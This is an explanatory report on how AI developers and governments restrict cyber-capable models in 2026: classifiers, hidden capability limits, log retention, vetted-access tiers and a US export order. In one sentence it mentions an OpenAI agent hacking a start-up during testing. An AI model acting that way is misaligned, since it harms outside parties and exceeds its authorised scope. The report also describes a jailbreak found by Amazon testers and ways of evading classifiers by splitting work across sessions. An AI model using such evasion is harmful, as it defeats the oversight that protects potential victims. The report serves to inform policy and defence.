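With so many false alarms, refusing every flagged request would drive away legitimate customers. Anthropic's apps therefore send a flagged request to a weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user. The API instead blocks the request by default and returns a reason, although a company building on the API can choose automatic rerouting. If the company neither handles blocked requests nor turns on rerouting, its product may stop working halfway through a task.

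Rerouting a request to a weaker model takes away the abilities that model lacks. In one of Anthropic's tests without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts on a simplified version of the Firefox browser, while Opus 4.8 did so in 22. Someone whose request goes to Opus 4.8 therefore loses most of the extra help with this kind of attack, but can still use Opus 4.8 for anything it can do and does not refuse.

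According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the later Claude Opus 5 uses the same two-stage screening for cybersecurity but falls back to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 does.

### Limits that users could not see

Fable 5 originally had another set of safeguards, aimed at people using it to develop advanced language models. They covered work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train a model across many machines. Anthropic wrote in the first version of the system card, quoted by Willison, that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively.

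The methods included changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations and making small changes to its weights. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the original text quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

AI researchers objected within hours, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for the kind of research it was hindering elsewhere.

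Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and made the limits visible, but kept them in place. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for refusals. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models, and the company argued that foreign adversaries could use Fable 5 to erode the American lead in chips and software.

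Hiding a limit makes it harder for people to learn what triggers it. But the classifier will sometimes be wrong, and a researcher it wrongly flagged would have received worse work without any reason to distrust it. Telling users about the limit solves that problem but doesn't answer Howard's objection, because the company that enforces the rule still competes with some of the people it restricts, as Apple does with its App Store.

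### Keeping records for 30 days

An attacker can split a job into pieces that each look like ordinary programming and spread them over several sessions and accounts. A classifier that examines one conversation at a time will probably miss this, so the developer needs to keep records of conversations and compare them.

Records also help against someone who keeps trying. Suppose, again for illustration, that each harmful attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier. Someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. On average, though, the first success comes after 99 failures, so a developer that keeps a record of flagged attempts has many chances to notice the account before then.

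The 30-day storage that Bedrock customers had to accept for Fable 5 came from a wider Anthropic rule covering all traffic to that model and others of similar capability. Some business customers previously had "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic didn't store their text. The company promised to log every time an employee looked at the new records and not to train models on them. Anthropic can keep text longer if it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under the rule, including Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026.

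Many customers in regulated industries found the rule hard to accept. Some have to control who sees legal documents or medical reports, and letting another company store their data can mean changing many contracts. Anthropic introduced safeguards for businesses with the release of Fable 5.1 in September, which it said could protect privacy as well as zero retention does, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The Stack notes that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

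Under Anthropic's arrangement, customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the records for misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic planned to introduce this in stages from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models for their internal applications with no retention, but the classifiers still check their requests as they arrive.

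The new arrangement suits a bank worried about a stolen key or a dishonest employee. It gives less protection if the customer is the wrongdoer, because the people who review the warnings work for that customer. Even full records can miss part of an attack spread over several months if they cover only a 30-day window.

### Reviewing jailbreaks and suspending accounts

People who review misuse also have to decide which jailbreaks need urgent attention, and AI companies have no common way of doing this. In June 2026 Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Its initial proposal was to score each jailbreak on four criteria:

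| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts could work much faster |
| Breadth | It helps with one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skill and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

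This is more useful than counting jailbreaks, because a technique that unlocks nothing new matters much less than one that helps with many attacks. The proposal doesn't explain how to combine the four scores or which total should trigger which response. The discoverability score can also change quickly. A technique known only to a government's hackers would score low, but could score high a day later if somebody published it. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to a power grid, Anthropic promised to start adding protections as soon as it confirmed the severity.

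If a customer breaks the rules, Anthropic's safeguards team can slow down the account, suspend it or close it. Suspension stops everything the account does, including any misuse that the classifiers missed. However, the customer keeps any answers it already has, and a determined offender may return under another name. Suspending a company that sends no safety identifiers can also cut off thousands of innocent users.

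### When another company sells the model

When a customer buys access to the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the customer's account is with the cloud provider, which handles logins, billing and quotas and can add its own checks. Google, for example, uses its own classifier to look for suspected child abuse in images that customers send to Anthropic's models. For some of the most capable models, including Fable, Google also requires 60 days of logs, whatever the developer's own practice. Microsoft's version of OpenAI's service adds its own staff permissions and private network connections.

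A customer of a cloud provider has to read two sets of rules, the developer's and the cloud provider's. Ansari warns that the developer's published description of its controls is no longer complete, because the cloud provider may apply controls that the customer can't change. These extra controls can catch misuse that the developer misses, but they can also block different requests, so a product may behave differently on two clouds even with the same model.

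Anthropic's 30-day rule applies on all three clouds, and Anthropic promises equivalent versions of the new business safeguards there. But under the AWS terms described earlier, AWS keeps the records and does not share them with Anthropic. An attacker who splits work between AWS and Anthropic's own API could therefore leave part of the evidence with each company.

Resale can also delay changes. When Anthropic was allowed to restore Fable 5 at the end of June, it set a date of 1 July for its own services but promised only to restore access through the three clouds as quickly as possible.

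### Why an available control may not satisfy a regulator

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, examined whether governments could build regulation on controls like these. The study covers twenty mechanisms that operate while a model is in use. Six monitor what happens, seven verify that the information is true, and seven enforce limits. Ansari looked for each one in documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, mostly dated May 2026, and rated its readiness on a four-point scale.

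Ansari gave fifteen of the twenty mechanisms the top rating. A mechanism gets this rating if at least one major provider already sells or runs a technical feature on which a regulator could build it. The fifteen include account identity, rate limits, output filters and suspension. Of the other five, Ansari rated two as near-term, two as needing years of research and one as speculative.

These ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreeing with Ansari on five and being one step more cautious on the other two. Accepting those two ratings would reduce the fifteen to thirteen. The weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74. That counts as substantial agreement, but changing a single rating would move it by about 0.13, and a version that treats all disagreements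 as equally serious gives only 0.53. Ansari also searched the documentation by keyword instead of reading it all, and may have missed some conditions attached to a feature.

Ansari then asked how well each mechanism would work against different adversaries. The matrix has four roles: the model's developer, the company that deploys it, the user and someone who retrains it. Each role has three levels of capability, up to that of a state. This table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms Ansari considered adequate against users and deployers:

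| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Nobody checked the matrix independently, so the exact numbers deserve less weight than the pattern. The pattern is plausible because most of these controls work only if the company running the model cooperates. A state that runs a model on its own machines can turn off the filters and has no provider to suspend its account. Someone who can retrain the model can also remove safeguards built into it, although a separate classifier on the provider's servers may still work.

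Anthropic, AWS, Google and OpenAI all offer output filtering, but in different forms. Anthropic runs its filters itself, while AWS sells a filter that customers configure. Google lets customers choose how strictly to block four kinds of harmful content. OpenAI runs its own checks and also offers a free checking service that the customer's software has to call. All four could comply with a law that merely required them to offer a filter, even if some customers used the weakest setting. A regulator would still not know whether the filter was on, how many harmful requests it missed or whether the provider had recently changed it.

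Reports on a model's capabilities have a similar weakness. Ansari counts them among the fifteen, but the developer usually writes them and could leave out a bad result or test a different model from the one it sells. The hidden limits on Fable 5 became public because Anthropic described them in its own 319-page system card. If a developer weakened a safeguard without saying so, outsiders might have just as much trouble finding out.

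A system that proves which model handled a request and which software was running would provide stronger evidence. Confidential computing can already provide some of this proof for rented machines, but Ansari found that none of the four providers offered it through their model APIs. Mathematical proofs could provide it without revealing the model's weights, but they are still far too slow for the largest models.

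## Who is let in to the most capable models?

A safety classifier can check what a user asks for, but a request to find flaws in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have also hindered legitimate security work.

Developers have begun to screen users as well as requests. In a verified-access programme, the developer checks who a user is and what work they do, then gives approved users a stronger or less restricted model than the public gets. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers have, suggested research into classifiers that would let authorised users through.

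*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example of how this works. A user asked for a working attack on a publicly known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered defensive help instead. The version for approved defenders wrote the attack, along with a vulnerable server to test it on. When the user asked to try the attack on a live target, that version also refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the least restricted version, prepared the attack. Nothing in the request showed that the user had permission to attack the target, so OpenAI was relying on checks it had already made and on the user's honesty afterwards.

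### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at exploiting software flaws to release widely. It gave the model to roughly 50 partners under Project Glasswing, a programme to secure the world's most important software. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic picked organisations where an attack on their software could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

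Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, so the partners had limited time to find and fix their flaws. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. The 200 partners were at most about 0.1% of that number. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that other organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

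### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic also had a Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which relaxed the safeguards on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security workers. On 6 October 2026, it merged the two schemes into one with three tiers (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). All three tiers include the Mythos models, with different safeguards.

Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and checking whether a suspected vulnerability is real. It is open to organisations and to individuals, including bug bounty hunters, who earn money by reporting flaws. Red Team Access adds exploit development and penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Specialized Access covers attack tests on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Red Team Access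 and Specialized Access are only for organisations.

Access to Mythos widened greatly in six months. In April it was available to about 50 organisations. By the autumn, an individual researcher with a passport and a paid Claude account could apply, and Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two days.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the guide for applicants, lists the requests that remain off limits in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion, election interference and anything with a stated malicious intent. Approval doesn't change the safeguards on biology. Members must also let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, unless their organisation already has an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models.

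Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". The guide doesn't explain what officials check or whether they can veto an applicant. Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for current models.

### OpenAI's programmes and ordinary accounts

OpenAI admitted more people from the start. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users who went through further checks could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted version of its model.

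In August OpenAI moved to two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the external filters that screen requests about cybersecurity, but the model itself still refuses some of them. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less often. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares them on a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

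| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For this kind of work, removing the filters made almost no difference because the model's training still limited what it would do. Daybreak Blue may still be useful for the more routine defensive work it is meant for, which the test left out. The test also measured the model's willingness more than its skill. On ExploitBench, under the standard limit on turns, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than the specialist model.

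According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not think vetting was enough for this model, so it limited the model to defensive tasks at launch and promised Daybreak users broader access later.

Some people who aren't seeking special access also face identity checks. *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (PYMNTS, June 2026) reported that Anthropic would ask some consumers for a government ID and sometimes a selfie to prevent abuse, enforce its rules and meet legal obligations.

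| Scheme | Who can get in | What they get | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations chosen by Anthropic | Early access to Mythos | Anthropic's security requirements |
| CVP, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Help with defensive work that the public models may block | Identity check, data retention |
| CVP, Red Team Access | Testing firms and in-house teams | Penetration testing and exploit development as well | Proof of expertise, background checks, up to 75 users |
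| CVP, Specialized Access | Organisations with authority to test critical systems | Attack tests on those systems as well | Review with the US government, up to 25 users |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | General models without the external cyber filters | Identity check, monitoring |
| Daybreak Red | Approved users with more advanced work | Specialist models that rarely refuse | Identity check, monitoring |
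| ID checks on ordinary Claude accounts | Some consumers | No extra abilities | Photo ID, sometimes a selfie |

### A small testing firm applies

Suppose a five-person company that tests other businesses' systems wants Red Team Access. One of its administrators applies through Anthropic's online portal, giving the firm's legal name, address and registration number and showing a photo ID. The firm must also attest that it does background checks, controls the devices its staff use and protects their logins against phishing.

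Next it has to prove that it is a testing firm. One strong proof is enough, such as an accreditation from an industry body or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A firm without one needs all of the following: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A firm founded six months ago that has no strong proof would therefore fail, even if its two testers were excellent.

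Anthropic aims to answer in two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that access while it waits. Once Anthropic approves the firm for the higher tier, the administrator sets up a separate workspace, adds the testers named in the application and turns off API keys.

The firm still can't test a client's systems, because approval covers only work on a member's own systems. It has to apply again to offer a "managed service", in which its staff use Claude and the client receives only finished work, such as a report. The second application takes about another week, and serving clients without approval is grounds for removal. This lets Anthropic find out how the work will reach clients, but it's an odd arrangement for a tier meant partly for companies that only test clients' systems.

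The process used to be simpler. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, September 2026) describes applying as an individual under the old scheme, after a classifier interrupted a session that involved no obvious attack. Van de Meer showed a photo ID, filled in a form about the work and offered a blog and public profiles as evidence. Anthropic now warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Van de Meer didn't resent the restriction and would have worried more if Anthropic had let anyone use Claude for this work.

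### Does vetting give defenders a lead?

The main argument for these programmes is that they let defenders fix their systems before attackers get equally good tools. According to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026), Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total have so far been rated high or critical severity. Anthropic considers the count too low because it comes from a survey of only some partners.

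But a flaw stays dangerous until somebody repairs it. Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page gives figures for only 65 open-source projects. It reports 1,885 possible issues, 661 patches and 458 patches accepted by the projects' maintainers, or about one accepted patch for every four possible issues. Some of the remaining issues may be false alarms or still under review, but more access to the model won't by itself give maintainers more time.

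Mythos's lead may also be smaller than it looks. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some researchers thought smaller, openly available models could already do much of what Mythos did. If so, restricting access to Mythos provides less protection and does less harm to those left out. The claim that Mythos adds little is hard to reconcile with the claim that exclusion from it is a serious injustice, although different critics tend to make the two claims.

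Vetting also covers only people who get access through official channels. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, described a group that gained access to Mythos Preview the month it launched. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating.

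### Who is left out, and who decides

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the agency would join Glasswing. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September but could not use the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic already had by then, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to its new model in May, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

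CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, objects that the EU spent weeks petitioning a private American company to see a threat to European infrastructure. It wants the EU to be able to test such models itself. CEPA, a Washington think tank, puts more of the blame on Europe. It suggests that Anthropic may have kept Mythos in a closed preview partly to stay outside the EU's AI Act, and adds that the US government no longer fully trusts its European allies. CEPA is guessing at Anthropic's motives, but under either explanation, ENISA's access would depend on decisions that Europeans don't control.

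Other countries may be worse off. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, lists 14 countries with organisations reportedly in Glasswing. Eight are in Europe and none are in Africa or Latin America, though the list may be incomplete.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) argues that a company's internal judgement should not be the only check on a technology that can find thousands of flaws in systems everyone depends on. It calls for independent audits, published performance figures and funded access for academics and civil society, but not necessarily for releasing the model to everyone. Anthropic now partly meets these demands by letting individual researchers apply for Defense Access. However, they still can't apply for the higher tiers, and getting help with security work is not the same as auditing Anthropic's decisions.

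In response to the charge that companies choose who counts as a legitimate defender, OpenAI says it doesn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to replace case-by-case judgement with clear criteria and automated checks. This would make decisions more consistent, but OpenAI would still write the criteria, and it earns money from the customers it admits.

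Anthropic has published some of its reasons for rejecting organisations. An October version of its guide to the Cyber Verification Program mentions the legal environment an organisation works in, including the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These concerns are reasonable, but they can count against an honest firm because of its location or clients. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days. The current guide describes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

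Those left out depend on members to share what they find, and Glasswing's confidentiality rules initially limited this. US Representative Josh Gottheimer objected that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had changed the rules to let members share important information outside the programme. Both developers also offer subsidies. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. Anthropic created a $35 million fund of usage credits in August, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

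### Identity documents and monitoring

Checking identities creates a store of passports and photographs that thieves might want. For ordinary Claude accounts, Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, which holds the IDs and selfies. This keeps them off Anthropic's systems, but a break-in at Persona could still expose them. Anthropic says it can look at them when it needs to, for instance in an appeal, and that it doesn't train models on them.

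Approved users also give up some privacy in their work. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the CVP as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without the usual filters. This is awkward for penetration testers, whose conversations with Claude may contain details of a client's unfixed vulnerabilities. Eligible members will be able to keep the records themselves once Anthropic's new business safeguards are available. The developer has good reason to monitor these users more closely, since it has removed safeguards that would otherwise prevent some harm.

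In *Papers at the Front Door*, Avis (2026) doubts that identity checks would have helped in a recent case. A hacker stole data on about 68,000 people from South Korean financial firms, using an open-source Chinese hacking tool together with commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Code. The security company CrowdStrike had no register of AI users, but traced a suspect through files the hacker had left open on the internet. Avis is right that investigators didn't need a register here, but a more careful criminal might not leave such files behind. The case better supports a different objection to identity checks, which is that the open-source tool carried out most of the attack and anyone can use it without approval.

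### What the developers have not published

Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have published how many people have applied to these programmes, how many they refused and why, or how many approved users they later removed for misuse. The available numbers are mostly about the size of the programmes and the flaws members found. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether small firms or applicants from poorer countries are refused more often, or whether vetted users cause less harm than the classifiers would have prevented.

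A count of removals would help, but it would be as ambiguous as Apple's and Google's counts of blocked apps. A low number could mean that the developer chose its users well or that it missed their misuse. A better test would be to have outsiders apply with false documents and approved users attempt forbidden tasks, then publish how many the developer caught.

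## What happened when the US government ordered access to two models cut off?

Anthropic normally decides who may use its models, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government withdrew the order 18 days later.

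### From release to shutdown

A week before Anthropic released the models, President Trump had signed an executive order that took a gentler approach. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dated 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. This part of the order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing of new AI models.

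Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the framework existed. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already strained. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when officials asked. Before Fable 5 came out, the NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls.

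Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells its models, was meanwhile testing Fable 5. Its researchers found prompts that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

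The two sides describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

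The letter, quoted in News Times (2026), required Anthropic to get an individual licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans at home, but the order took effect at once, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

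### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without a deal. Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions and requested answers by 26 June. They asked whether other models had the same capability, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

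On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, though Fable 5 stayed offline. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex and for their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 organisations, all in the US. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time".

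The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier, which blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, tried the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

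If that summary is accurate, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when it issued the order, which is awkward for the department. Outsiders can't easily check the summary. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that officials had told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

Anthropic also committed to give government agencies early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, assign teams and computing power to joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. These commitments resemble the voluntary framework in the executive order. But Lutnick's letter of 26 June shows that Anthropic had already promised to cooperate on standards and releases while its main new product was still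 off the market. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and that the risk of another shutdown could put off investors.

### The legal theory

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The department doesn't publish these letters.

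Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the June letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

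Both provisions control exports of items that the law covers, and it was not obvious that Fable 5 was one. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered model weights, but Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. In export law, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not say what that item was.

Treating access as an export was a bigger step, because API users never receive the weights and BIS had said in old opinions that remote use of software was not an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the US also counts as exporting it to that person's country. But the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes BIS's 2016 explanation that potential access alone is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

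The government could answer that a foreign developer might copy the model through distillation. According to the essay, the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make an answer from Fable 5 count as a release. This argument is convincing when a lawyer asks Fable 5 to check a contract, but less so when a company sends millions of queries to train a rival model. Lutnick's order treated both cases alike.

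In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written before the letter became public, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government, calling its authority "plausible" and considering how far it might extend. Export law fits the model weights best, but controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, not ordinary users. Export law might also cover dangerous answers, such as information needed to use controlled hacking tools. Banning all foreign access would then be a precaution, justified only if Anthropic's filters didn't work. However, the letter named the two models and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

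The order's geographic scope is also hard to explain, because section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, yet the order applied to Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. The House members also asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as section 4817 requires before it identifies a technology as emerging.

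### A customer sues

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, uses Anthropic's models to build software for lawyers. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion's software team included Canadians working in Canada, and the company called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

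Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion had a stronger legal position than Parler had against AWS because it was suing a government department, which needs legal authority for its actions.

The court never decided the question, because Legion dropped the suit once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying that without clear rules, every company building on American AI faces the same threat. The lawyer was speaking for a client, but nothing in the outcome prevents Commerce from sending another such letter, and a short order can easily end before a judge rules on it.

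Some members of Congress would prefer a law written for the purpose. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported in July that Ted Lieu, one of the four House members who had written to Lutnick, had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act with a Republican colleague. The bill responded to a different incident, in which an OpenAI agent hacked a start-up during testing.

### OpenAI accepts a request

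OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick sent his second letter to Anthropic, but only to a small group. Two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release while the administration worked out how to test new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 partners got access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

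Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company went along with the process because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

OpenAI could legally have refused, but two weeks earlier it had seen access to a competitor's best models cut off in one evening. On 13 June, a person familiar with the matter had already told Axios that the Anthropic order was "a de-facto licensing regime" that would make other companies comply. The executive order's assurance about licensing did not prevent this, because it limited only what agencies could do under that part of the order, and Commerce was using export law.

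The request still did less damage than the directive. GPT-5.6 was new, so nobody lost a service they had built a product on, and OpenAI had to give access only to organisations it could name.

### China's draft leaves out APIs

In October China proposed export controls that treat access differently. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) describes a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. China would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for uses such as national defence. It could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) or with certain world-leading abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size, though the draft names no models.

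China's proposals cover deploying a restricted model overseas but exclude access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company might need permission to install a restricted model in a data centre in Singapore, but it could serve customers there from machines in China without permission. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes this as a distinction between transferring technology and providing access. BIS made much the same distinction in its old opinions, but Lutnick's letter departed from it by restricting access.

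The Chinese approach has a commercial advantage because developers can keep selling to foreigners. It also makes some sense for security, because a company can still withdraw API access later. But it would do nothing to stop a foreigner from using the model over the internet to prepare an attack, which was the danger that worried the US government in June.

### Was the order justified?

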